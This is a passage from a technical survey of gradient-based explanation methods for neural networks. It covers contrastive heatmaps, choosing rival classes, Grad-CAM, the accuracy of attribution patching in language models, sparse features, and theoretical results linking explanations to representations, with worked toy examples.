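*Mind the Gaps* (2026) applies the same idea to repairing language models that write code. It pairs each correct token (a word or part of a word) with the highest-scoring other token, and treats the position as a failure if the correct token's lead in logits is below a set margin. Narrow successes therefore count as failures, which seems sensible because a small change may erase a narrow lead. The direction of repair depends on the difference between the two tokens' output weights, which in the toy network is (2, −1) − (2, 1) = (0, −2).

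A third choice is to use a rival class Q as the label, to explain why the network predicted P rather than Q. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this, Contrast-CAM, which computes the cross-entropy loss with Q as the label and backpropagates it to the last convolutional layer. The averaged gradients then weight the activation maps, as in Grad-CAM. Contrast-CAM keeps the sign of the gradients, because a feature that raises the loss for Q is evidence against Q.

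| Label and sign | Question | Fur | Ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat", sign reversed | Why cat? | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| "dog", sign reversed | What would make it more of a dog? | 0.03 | −1.46 |
| "dog", sign kept | Why cat rather than dog? | −0.03 | 1.46 |
| "car", sign kept | Why cat rather than car? | 3.97 | 0.46 |

Against "dog" the evidence is the ears, and against "car" it is mostly the fur.

Prabhushankar and colleagues' pictures look much like this. When a network identified a bull mastiff, the contrast with "boxer" highlighted the snout. On a "no right turn" sign, the contrast with a similar sign highlighted the place where the bottom of the arrow was missing, and on a convertible, the contrast with a coupé highlighted the roof. Prabhushankar and colleagues judge these recognition examples only by eye. They don't blur or remove the highlighted regions to see whether the rival class's score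 rises, so the examples are weak evidence that the network uses those regions.

They also computed all 999 possible contrasts for the bull mastiff and found most of them nearly the same. They attribute this to the dog's face distinguishing it equally well from a golf ball and a minibus. Another possible reason is algebraic. The loss gradient for Q includes a weighted average of the logit gradients that is the same for every Q, so two contrasts can differ only through the logit gradient of Q. If unlikely classes have small logit gradients, as Eriksson and colleagues' experiments suggest, the map for an unrelated class is close to the ordinary logit map for the predicted class.

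The average in Contrast-CAM includes every class with a noticeable probability, so the method is also not quite a comparison of two classes. Subtracting the loss for P from the loss for Q gives an exact comparison. The softmax denominators cancel, leaving z_P − z_Q, whose gradient for "cat" and "dog" is exactly (0, 2).

When Q is the predicted class, the map shows what keeps the network from being more confident. In Prabhushankar and colleagues' photograph of a bull mastiff with a cat, the map highlights the cat. In the toy example, the loss gradient for "cat" with respect to the inputs has one positive entry, 0.271 for x₃, the input that weakens the evidence of pointed ears.

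AlRegib and Prabhushankar compare this family with Counterfactual-CAM, which reverses the sign of the predicted class's logit gradient. They present it as an answer to "what if P were not in the image?", and for the same photograph it also highlights the cat. The map shows which features lower the logit for "bull mastiff". The network might rely on those features if the dog were absent, but that is only a guess, because the method doesn't remove the dog and run the network again.

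### Which rival?

The class with the second highest probability is a natural rival when a photograph has one object, but it can be a poor choice when there are several. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, by Xie, Li and colleagues, gives the example of a photograph with a cello on one side and a guitar on the other. The network's probabilities are 0.839 for "cello", 0.081 for "acoustic guitar", 0.036 for "banjo", 0.021 for "violin" and 0.008 for "electric guitar". The second class, "acoustic guitar", describes the other object, so comparing it with "cello" shows where the cello is, but not why the network prefers "cello" to "violin". The weighted contrast doesn't solve this, because it gives "acoustic guitar" about half of the total weight and "violin" only 13%.

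Xie and colleagues therefore group the labels first. They run the classifier over its training images, record the top labels for each image, and cluster labels that often appear together. "Cello" and "violin" form one cluster, and the guitars and banjo form another. One set of heatmaps then contrasts the clusters and locates the objects. A second set contrasts the labels within each cluster and, for the cello, highlights the bottom of the instrument's body.

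A user study tested whether people could use the maps. Participants saw two heatmaps for an image and had to match them to two easily confused labels. Postgraduates in a machine learning course were right 83% of the time with the two-stage maps and 45% with separate maps for each class, and first-year undergraduates were right 75% and 40% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the separate maps didn't help participants tell the labels apart. Each group had only 60 people, divided among three methods. The underlying maps came from RISE, which hides random parts of the image and doesn't use gradients, so the result supports contrasting classes but doesn't test the loss gradient.

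A simpler approach is to subtract only part of the rival's logit. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, use the gradient of z_c − 0.6z_d and average the resulting weights over the three most similar classes. They mask the 5% of pixels with the highest values and measure how much more the target's probability falls than that of the most similar class. On a collection of 525 bird species, the choice of rival had a clear effect:

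| Rival | Relative fall in probability |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Grad-CAM) | 0.174 |
| Second most likely class | 0.198 |
| Third most likely class | 0.178 |
| Fourth most likely class | 0.174 |
| Average of the three | 0.192 |

Comparing with the fourth most likely class worked no better than using no rival class. Comparing with the second most likely class did best, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this directly optimises the score. They chose the average because it did best on an ordinary deletion test. The advantage over Grad-CAM was also small on their other datasets, at 0.112 against 0.101 on the 200 bird species of CUB-200 and 0.060 against 0.055 on cars.

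The factor of 0.6 has a drawback that the paper doesn't test. If someone adds the same function to every logit, 40% of it remains after the subtraction. In the toy network, adding 5x₁ changes the input gradient of z_cat − 0.6z_dog from (0.8, 2.4, −0.8) to (2.8, 2.4, −0.8), so x₁ again becomes the largest entry. A factor of 1 would avoid this. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the relative fall peaked at 0.8 and then declined only slightly, so a factor of 1 would probably work nearly as well.

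To make Grad-CAM harder to manipulate, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, subtract a combination of the rival logits from the chosen class's logit, with the rivals' weights in the gradient summing to one. They compare three ways of combining the rivals: the mean, the maximum and the log-sum-exp. The log-sum-exp version equals the log-odds plus a constant, so it has the same gradient as the log-odds. For many classes they recommend the mean, because it varies less and, on an ordinary network, gives nearly the same map as Grad-CAM. The mean is still a poor choice for separating close competitors, because it gives "car" the same weight as "dog". In the toy example it gives (2, 1.5), so fur is again the most important feature.

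### CASE: rivals from the confusion matrix

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, choose the rivals from the network's past mistakes. A confusion matrix counts, for each pair of classes, how often the network mistakes one for the other on validation images. For each class, CASE takes the three classes that the network most often confuses with it and averages their logit gradients. With g for the logit gradient of the class to be explained and r for that average, it computes

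g − (g · r / ‖r‖²) r

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. This removes the part of g that lies along r. What is left weights the activations in the last convolutional layer, and negative values in the resulting map become zero.

Williamson and colleagues describe this as removing the evidence that the classes share, which is roughly right when g and r point in similar directions. With "dog" as the only rival, g · r is 3 and ‖r‖² is 5, so CASE subtracts 0.6 times the dog gradient and gets (0.8, 1.6). The factor happens to be the same as in Finer-CAM. Ears get the larger value, 1.6, but fur keeps 0.8 even though it doesn't distinguish cats from dogs.

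The formula can also remove support for the label being explained. With "dog" and "car" as rivals, r is (0, −0.5), since their fur entries cancel and ears count against them on average. The projection then removes everything along the ears axis, including the ears' support for "cat", and leaves (2, 0). Ordinary subtraction would have increased the ears entry. Classes that a network often confuses probably have similar gradients, so this reversal may be uncommon on real images, but the formula allows it.

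The paper checks for a different problem, that almost nothing of the gradient remains when g and r are nearly parallel. None of 4,774 maps had a remainder shorter than a ten-thousandth of the original gradient's length. This check would not detect the reversal, because the remainder (2, 0) is 89% as long as the original gradient (2, 1).

Williamson and colleagues ran two main tests on four convolutional networks. For each network, they sampled 1,000 ImageNet validation images and kept those it classified correctly. The first test measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the maps for the two most likely classes. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. CASE passed on all four networks (p < 0.0001 for each). Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet. ScoreCAM, which measures each activation map's effect on the output instead of using gradients, passed on every network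 except VGG.

This shows that CASE gives different maps for different classes, but it doesn't show that the differences are right. Two random maps would share about 5% of their top pixels and would pass easily. The second test is therefore the more important one. It removed the top 5% of pixels and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability:

| Network | CASE | Grad-CAM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
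| ConvNeXt | 0.205 | 0.192 | 0.35 |
| DenseNet | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.54 |
| ResNet | 0.141 | 0.136 | 0.37 |
| VGG | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.84 |

None of the differences is significant. On VGG, two other methods, LayerCAM (0.154) and ScoreCAM (0.147), did significantly better than CASE. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ as better than CASE, but the value it reports for Grad-CAM++ is lower, at 0.102.

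So the pixels CASE finds matter about as much as Grad-CAM's and vary more with the class. The second test still doesn't check the main claim, because it doesn't measure whether removing the pixels helps the rival. The paper also doesn't compare CASE with any other contrastive method. Using one, three, five or ten rivals made little difference, which suggests that the number isn't important. A possible weakness is that the confusion matrix gives the same rivals for every image of a class. If a cat's closest competitor in one unusual photograph is a cushion, the confusion matrix probably won't reflect that, though the softmax weights will.

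| Method, for "cat" | Fur | Ears |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.12 | 1.97 |
| Difference from "dog" | 0 | 2 |
| Finer-CAM's difference from "dog" | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Mean contrast | 2 | 1.5 |
| CASE, "dog" as rival | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| CASE, "dog" and "car" as rivals | 2 | 0 |

For a single prediction, the weighted contrast is the safest default because it doesn't require choosing a rival class, and its weights depend on which classes compete for that input.

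### Choosing a rival for a language model

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, many of them equally acceptable, so finding a useful alternative for comparison is harder. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain a model's mistakes using the logit difference between a wrong token and a correct alternative. They look for the first token at which the answer goes wrong. Four language models propose candidates, and people check those on which at least two agree. They accept an alternative only if substituting it for the wrong token leads the model to a correct answer.

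They also require a gap of more than 1 between the two logits, because running the same model at a different numerical precision can change the gap by up to about 0.5. The toy network's cat and dog logits differ by exactly 1, so they would not meet this requirement.

Only 17.0% of failures on long agent tasks met all the conditions, compared with about 20% on coding and instruction-following and 40.7% on mathematics. The explanations were informative for only some of these failures. Tan and colleagues use relevance propagation, a modified form of gradient times input, so their results don't measure how well plain gradients would do, but a clear rival would be just as hard to find.

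### Common errors

It is easy to forget to reverse the sign, because training software minimises the loss and returns its gradient. In the example, the only positive entry before step 5 belongs to x₃, the one feature that counts against "cat", so a map that shows only positive values would highlight the wrong feature. Taking absolute values would hide the mistake without correcting it.

Raw magnitudes of the loss gradient aren't comparable between inputs. If every feature of the example is ten times larger, the logits are again 25, 15 and −20, and the ears entry of the gradient shrinks from 0.542 to 0.00009, but the network doesn't rely on ears 6,000 times less. Dividing by 1 − π_c, as in step 6, removes this effect.

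Averaging over a batch causes two problems. PyTorch's cross-entropy function returns the mean loss of the batch by default, so in a batch of 32 the entry of 0.574 becomes 0.018. Summing the losses fixes this, provided the inputs don't affect one another through batch normalisation. Averaging the gradients is a bigger mistake if the goal is to explain individual predictions. The average gradient of the example and its tenfold version is almost exactly half the example's gradient, because the confident input contributes nearly nothing. Features that support the label in one image and count against it in another also cancel out.

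Code adapted from a training loop usually passes the true label to the loss. This causes errors only on misclassified inputs, where the true and predicted labels differ, but those are often the inputs people most want explained. If the network classifies a dog as a cat, using the true label makes the ears entry −1.46 instead of 0.54. A reader who believed the map explained the prediction would then wrongly conclude that pointed ears counted against "cat".

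## Choosing the layer: gradients at the input and at hidden activations

The layer where the backward pass stops determines whether an explanation is in terms of input features or hidden units. It also affects how much the gradient can vary between inputs, and the gradient varies little at the penultimate layer.

### The penultimate layer

Each logit is z_k = w_k · p(x) + b_k, so the gradient of z_k with respect to p(x) is w_k, the weights of class k. This gradient is the same for every input, as in a linear classifier.

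The loss gradient for a label c is

Σ_j (π_j − y_j) w_j

where y_j is 1 for the chosen label and 0 for every other class. The input affects this sum only through the probabilities. The coefficients add up to zero, so the sum can also be written as

Σ_{j≠c} π_j (w_j − w_c)

The loss gradient at the penultimate layer is a combination of K − 1 differences between class weights. In a network with ten classes and 512 penultimate units, the gradients for every input and label lie in the same nine-dimensional subspace.

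The loss gradient has no component in the other 503 dimensions. If p(x) moves at right angles to all the weight differences, every logit changes by the same amount and no probability changes. These dimensions may still hold a lot of information, such as the background of a photograph or the pose of an animal. In a network trained well past perfect accuracy, the activations tend to line up with the class weights, which leaves less room for such information. An explanation of the prediction can omit it because the prediction doesn't use it, but the omission matters a great deal when the question is what the network has learned.

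Inside the nine dimensions, recovery is complete, at least in exact arithmetic. If the weight differences are linearly independent, the gradient determines all the probabilities. Each ratio of probabilities then gives a linear equation for the activations:

log(π_j / π_c) = (w_j − w_c) · p(x) + b_j − b_c

The loss gradient fixes nine coordinates of p(x) and does not determine the rest. The toy network with fur and ears makes the gradient look more informative than this, because its three classes give two equations, which are enough to recover the activations of its only two hidden units.

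### How the Jacobian brings the input back

At earlier layers, the gradient also includes the Jacobian of the layers in between, which depends on the input. In the toy network, the input (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) activates both hidden units. The input (0.4, 0.1, 0.8) leaves the ears unit off, because 0.1 − 0.5×0.8 is negative. At the hidden layer, the cat logit gradient is (2, 1) for both inputs. At the input layer, it is (2, 3, −0.5) for the first and (2, 2, 0) for the second, because small changes to the second input's features don't affect the logit through the ears unit.

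In a network built only from linear layers and ReLU, the Jacobian depends on which units are active, not on how large their activations are. Two images with the same active units and the same probabilities therefore have identical loss gradients at the pixels, even if their activations differ.

For any one image, the loss gradients for all ten labels still span at most nine dimensions, because multiplying by a matrix can't add dimensions. But the subspace they span changes as the active units change, so over a whole dataset the gradients can cover many more directions. This is why gradients at earlier layers can reveal more about the representation than those at the last layer.

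### Grad-CAM

The last convolutional layer is a popular compromise. Its units respond to parts of objects, but they still have positions in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, turned its gradients into a heatmap as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every activation in the layer. The activations form channels, and each channel is a grid of responses to one kind of pattern.
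2. Average the gradient over all positions in a channel, which gives one weight per channel.
3. Multiply each channel's activation map by its weight and add up the results.
4. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the map to the size of the image.

Suppose a layer has only two positions, left and right. A fur channel has activations (3, 1) and gradients (0.2, 0.4), so its weight, the mean gradient, is 0.3. A wheel channel has activations (0, 4) and gradients (−0.1, −0.3), so its weight is −0.2. The weighted sum of the activations is 0.9 on the left and −0.5 on the right, so the final map highlights only the left.

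Some networks average each channel over the image and feed the averages directly into the softmax layer. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that in these networks the Grad-CAM weights are the class weights w_c, up to a constant factor. This follows from the penultimate-layer formula, since the channel averages are p(x). The weights for a class are therefore the same for every image, and the heatmap differs between images only because the activation maps do. Before step 4, the heatmap's values add up exactly to the logit minus the constant b_c.

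When more layers lie between the convolutional layer and the output, the averaging in step 2 can lose information. A channel with a gradient of +1 at the top of the image and −1 at the bottom gets a weight of zero and disappears from the map, although the prediction depends on it in both places.

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted maps that separate classes. They tested a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer with guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, and its pixel-level maps for the two animals were nearly identical. Each Grad-CAM map covered only the animal whose class was being explained. This separation isn't guaranteed, since Cai's logit map for "tiger cat" also covered the boxer. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that the maps became steadily worse at earlier layers, whose units cover smaller patches of the image and respond to simpler patterns. Grad-CAM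 and Contrast-CAM therefore use the last convolutional layer.

### Estimating the effect of removing a unit

The gradient at a hidden unit gives the effect of a small change, but a more natural test of a unit's importance is to set its activation to zero. The first-order estimate of the resulting change in an output s is

−a × ∂s/∂a

where a is the unit's activation. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, describe activation times gradient as the extension of gradient times input to any hidden layer.

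At the penultimate layer, the estimate is exact for a logit, because the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, but it can be badly wrong for the loss. In the toy network, removing the ears unit raises the loss for "cat" by 0.381, compared with an estimate of 0.271. Removing the fur unit raises it by 0.359, about eleven times the estimate of 0.032.

The estimate for fur fails because fur is the feature that rules out "car". A small reduction in fur hardly matters, but removing it completely raises the probability of "car" from under 1% to 31%. The loss gradient gave ears about 17 times the importance of fur, which is correct for small changes, but the two matter almost equally when removed.

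### Influence averaged over a set of inputs

A gradient at one input explains one prediction. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, generalise it with three choices: a layer, a quantity to differentiate and a set of inputs, described by a probability distribution P. The influence of unit j is the average of its gradient over that distribution:

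influence of j = average over x from P of ∂s/∂a_j

The gradient averaged over a distribution P of inputs is the ordinary gradient if P is a single image. If P covers all images of cats, the average describes what the network generally uses to recognise cats. For inputs, the average gradient is provably the only measure of influence that satisfies three axioms. First, a feature's influence in a linear model must equal its coefficient. Second, two functions with the same derivatives wherever P has probability must give the same influence. Third, the influence under a mixture of two distributions must be the average of their separate influences, weighted in the same proportions. The proof replaces the function at each point with its linear approximation, which the first two axioms allow, and then averages over P. Two more axioms extend the result to hidden units.

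The axioms don't address what happens when a unit is removed, so experiments are needed to show whether removing influential units affects the output. Leino and colleagues tested this on VGG16, an image network, with five randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They switched off units in the first fully connected layer in order of influence and recorded how fast the class's output fell. A ranking averaged over the class worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each image. For pixels ranked by integrated gradients, the averaged ranking was clearly worse. This difference makes sense because a cat can appear anywhere in a photograph, while a unit that responds to cats stays in the same place in the network.

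They then kept only the units with the strongest positive and negative influence on a class and set the rest of the 4,096 to zero. The table gives the share of each class's images that the network recognised. The last column gives this share when they ranked units by average activation instead of influence.

| Class | Original network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
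| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

None of the reduced networks wrongly assigned another image to the class. The best reduced networks used less than a quarter of the units, and as few as 1% were enough to match the original network. When units were chosen by activation instead, matching it took at least half the layer. So a unit can be very active on images of a class but contribute little to recognising it, and the gradient reflects that contribution better than activation does.

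The result shows that a few influential units are sufficient, but the original network may rely on others too. A network that recognises 71% of chainsaws behaves quite differently from one that recognises 14%. Leino and colleagues also tried several numbers of units and reported the best result, which favours both kinds of reduced network over the original.

Another experiment used the difference between the outputs for "sports car" and "convertible", at a middle convolutional layer. In most images, the most influential channel responded to the hard top of the car. With the output for "sports car" alone, the top two channels responded to the wheel and the side, which both kinds of car have. The researchers judged these pictures by eye.

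### Explaining an embedding without any class

The quantities so far all depend on a class, so they leave out any part of the representation that doesn't affect the class scores. Bertolini and colleagues wanted to explain networks trained without class labels, which have no logit to differentiate. They compute the gradient of each component of an embedding, such as the output of the last convolutional layer, with respect to the input or an earlier layer.

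These gradients are the rows of the Jacobian. A class explanation is a weighted sum of the same rows, with weights that come from the loss or the logit. The ten-class example has 512 rows, but the loss can combine them in only nine independent ways, so the separate rows contain information that those combinations leave out.

Inspecting 512 maps for each image would be tedious, so Bertolini and colleagues combine them. A plain average lets positive and negative values cancel. Averaging absolute values avoids this but highlights nearly everything. They propose the variance across components, which highlights places where the components differ and gives a sparser map. They suggest using absolute values throughout to look for parts of the image that don't affect the embedding.

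An embedding map can't replace a class map. If the embedding encodes the background in detail, the map will highlight the background, whether or not any prediction depends on it.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model predicts the next token by classification, and each token in its vocabulary is a class. Its hidden state at each position, the residual stream, is a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model normalises this list and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, whose rows, one per token, serve as the class weights w_k.

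In a language model, the vocabulary is usually larger than the residual stream is wide, so K − 1 no longer limits the loss gradient at the penultimate layer, and the gradient can in principle point in any direction. But if two tokens share nearly all the probability, the gradient lies almost entirely along the difference between their weights.

That difference is also the gradient of z_a − z_b, the contrast between two tokens, at the last normalised state. Suppose a model has read "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". A component's score on the contrast between "Mary" and "John" measures how much it favours one name over the other. A component that raises the logits of all names equally scores zero, although the model may need it to produce a name at all. At earlier layers, the Jacobian is used to compute the gradient of the contrast with respect to the outputs of individual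 attention heads, which move information between positions, and of individual neurons.

### Attribution patching

Setting a language model's activation to zero often puts the model in a state that no text would produce. Activation patching avoids this by running the model on a second prompt, such as the original with its names swapped, and copying a component's activation from that run into the original run. The resulting change in the output is the component's effect.

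Doing this for every component is slow. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) puts the cost at one forward pass per component per prompt, so 1,000 prompts and 10,000 neurons need ten million passes. Attribution patching estimates all the effects for a prompt from one backward pass:

estimated effect = (gradient of s at a) · (a′ − a)

Here a is the component's original activation, and a′ is its activation on the other prompt. Setting a′ = 0 gives the estimate for removing a unit.

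Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with the results of actual patching in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They measured effects on the log-probability of the correct token. For the five components with the largest true effects, they divided the average error by the range of true effects. This relative error was between 7.4% and 68.7% across fourteen combinations of model and task.

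They trace most of it to curvature. The next term in the expansion after the gradient is

½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to a. The term can be computed with one extra backward pass, without building H. When the patch is large, one can divide it into steps and correct each step separately. The toy network shows why the steps help:

| Unit removed | Gradient only | With curvature | With curvature, five steps | Actual rise in loss |
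|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0.271 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| Fur | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0.339 | 0.359 |

The correction worked well on real models for some tasks and hardly at all for others. In the table below, "names" is the task with Mary and John, and "facts" is the task of completing a factual statement.

| Model and task | Gradient only | With curvature | With curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
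| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The errors on facts stay large even with five steps, perhaps partly because of the prompts rather than the task. For names, Zhang and Wang swapped one name for another, but for facts they replaced a word with a random token, which probably moves the activations further from their original values.

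The curvature comes mainly from the layers after the patched component. It was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), so a correction based on the component alone made the estimates far worse.

Gradient estimates preserve the ranking of effects better than their sizes. On GPT-2's name task, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important attention heads. But it ranked the head with the seventh-largest true effect 27th, because the gradient understated that effect by a factor of 4.4. Someone looking for the circuit behind a behaviour could easily have discarded that head.

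Zhang and Wang propose using the ratio of the curvature term's size to the estimate's size as a warning sign for such cases. For the underrated head, the ratio was 1.32. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. The ratio is a reasonable way to decide which components to check, but a poor basis for throwing any out.

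Averaging over more prompts doesn't reliably remove the errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error, and that a component's error tended to have the same sign from one prompt to the next. The paper used the logit difference between two tokens, so the problem isn't limited to log-probabilities.

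The regularity also makes the errors partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues patched a few components exactly on a set of practice prompts and used the errors they found to correct averages over new prompts. The correction cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion but raised it by 52% on the name task with one model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the correction needs checking too.

### Where the gradient misses an effect entirely

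Attention is a common source of failure because it contains a softmax. If an attention weight α is close to zero, its derivative with respect to its score is about α, so the gradient through that weight is also close to zero. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that the score must change by about log(1/α) before the weight becomes large, which is about 7 for α = 0.001. An intervention can change the score by that much, and the gradient at the starting point gives almost no indication of the effect.

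The same paper finds that gradients taken halfway between a and a′ are more accurate. On mirrored sets of prompts, the error of the usual starting-point gradients is about twice as large and has the opposite sign. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole path, but Zhang and Wang estimate that doing this separately for every head of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

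The worst published case comes from robotics. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a spoken or written command into movements. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.089, which is not significantly different from zero. When the researchers changed the direction in a command, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change they tried, but actual patching gave a negative effect. For the other changes, the estimates were reasonable in early layers and too small in later ones. One would expect the opposite, since later layers have less of the network after them to add curvature. Attribution patching evidently needs testing on each new architecture, even if it worked on an earlier one.

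### Gradients on sparse features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features that are easier to name. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d_i is a fixed direction, and f_i, which is usually zero, is the strength of feature i for this input. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to f_i is d_i · ∇_h s, the layer's gradient along the feature's direction. In the toy network, the contrast between "cat" and "dog" has the gradient (0, 2) at the hidden layer, so a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) has a gradient of 1.6. Multiplying this gradient by the change in f_i between two prompts gives the attribution-patching estimate for the feature.

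The features therefore add no information to the gradient, but they express it in terms that may be easier to read, provided the autoencoder reconstructs the activations well. The part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct also has a gradient, which a list of features omits.

There is less evidence on accuracy for sparse features than for heads and neurons. Zhang and Wang note that the autoencoder's own nonlinearity adds another source of curvature, but they leave its size to future work. Zhang and colleagues also name sparse features as the next test of their correction. Until these tests are done, it seems sensible to confirm the top few features by changing them and running the model.

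### Directions from averaged Jacobians

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) uses derivatives to define part of a language model's representation. It introduces the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens takes the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to that layer's activations, and averages it over 1,000 prompts, all positions in them and all later positions. Multiplying this average by the unembedding matrix gives one direction per token. If we ignore the final normalisation, each direction is the average gradient of its token's logit, so it is an influence in Leino and colleagues' sense, with ordinary text as the set of inputs.

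Averaging the Jacobian removes its dependence on the input and leaves a fixed list of directions at each layer, much like the class weights at the penultimate layer. Comparing an activation with these directions ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later.

Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually at most 25, the J-space. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variance of the activations but has a large effect on what the model reports. In one test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and split each item's representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Replacing the inside part with that of another item brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced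 the outside part.

Some of this is built in, since the directions come from effects on output tokens. The behavior that the exchange leaves unchanged is more informative. *J-Space* (2026), an article explaining the work, reports that the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in a test with a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. So the model also represents the language in a form that the averaged gradients miss. In a broader test of replacing one concept with another, the answer changed as intended in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

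In roughly the first third of the layers, the word lists are mostly noise. Those layers still affect the output, but their effects may depend too much on context for an average to capture, or may not correspond to single words.

### What each layer can and cannot show

The penultimate layer is enough for studying which classes compete, and its gradient is easy to check. A middle layer is better for studying which internal features matter, but the gradient should then be used to pick which features to test by intervention.

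| Where the gradient stops | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer, logit | Which units support the class in general | Anything specific to this input |
| Penultimate layer, loss | Which classes compete with the label for this input | Information that no class uses |
| Last convolutional layer, with Grad-CAM | Roughly where the evidence for a class lies | Fine detail, or channels whose effects cancel between positions |
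| Middle layers | Which units or features a small change would act through | The effect of removing or replacing a unit, without an intervention |
| Middle layers, averaged over many inputs | Which units or directions matter across contexts | Effects that depend on the context |
| Input | Which pixels or words the prediction is sensitive to | Which hidden features are responsible |

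## What can be proved about the link between explanation and representation

Wolf and colleagues looked for links between explanations and hidden layers that hold for whole families of networks. Two of their theorems, on how such links carry over from one layer to another, are simple and correct. Their theorem on multiclass networks is false as stated, because its proof does not cover inputs near the boundary between two classes. The theorem holds under an extra assumption, but even then it proves only that similar representations get similar explanations (dependence). The converse, recovery, fails for logit gradients in practically any ReLU network.

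### The framework

The framework splits a classifier h into a representation f and the layers that follow it. Wolf and colleagues describe the output of an explanation function g as a blend of the input x and the predicted label h(x). Their example is a text explaining that a photograph shows broccoli because the plant is green and has a flowering head and a thick stem. The text depends on both the photograph, which shows these features, and the label, because broccoli is known to have them.

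The function g is specific to one network. The theory does not cover the algorithm that produces g from a network, such as backpropagation, or whether people understand the result.

| Property | Definition |
|---|---|
| f is consistent with g | If two explanations are within ε, the activations are within β(ε) |
| f is explainable by g | If two sets of activations are within ε, the explanations are within γ(ε) |
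| f is second-order explainable by g | If the activations are within ε₀ and the Jacobians of f are within ε₁, the explanations are within γ(ε₀, ε₁) |
| f is equivalent to g | f is both consistent with g and explainable by g |
| g is valid | Some function recovers the predicted label from the explanation with an error rate of at most ε₀ |
| g is complete | Anything computed from the input that shares at most ε bits of information with the explanation has an error rate of at least α in predicting the label |

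Some useless explanations satisfy these definitions. A blank map makes every representation explainable, because the distance between two blank maps is zero. Requiring validity rules out the blank map, but an explanation that only repeats the label is still perfectly valid. An explanation that returns the whole input is also perfectly valid, because running the network on that input gives the label.

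A logit gradient, however, can fail to be valid. In the earlier one-unit network, one class has the logit 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and the other has a constant logit of 0.5. At x = 0.2 the network predicts the second class, whose logit has gradient 0. At x = 2 it predicts the first class, whose logit also has gradient 0 at that point. The two inputs have different labels but the same explanation, so no function of the explanation can recover both labels.

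### Valid and complete explanations

By Theorem 4 in the paper, a valid explanation is also complete. Suppose a quantity computed from the input shares at most ε bits with the explanation. The explanation nearly determines the label, so the quantity shares at most ε + 2√ε₀ bits with the label, which is too little to predict the label well.

The theorem covers only two classes, and its formula contains a mistake. For two equally common classes, the paper gives the minimum error rate as

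α = √(2 − ε − 2√ε₀) − 1

but the last step of the proof solves a quadratic equation for √α, so the right-hand side should be squared. The printed version is sometimes false. Take sixteen equally likely inputs, eight in each class, and let the explanation be the label itself. Let the other quantity be a copy of the label that is wrong for one input in each class. It shares about 0.46 bits with the explanation and has an error rate of 12.5%. The printed formula says that the error rate must be at least 24%, while the squared one says 6%.

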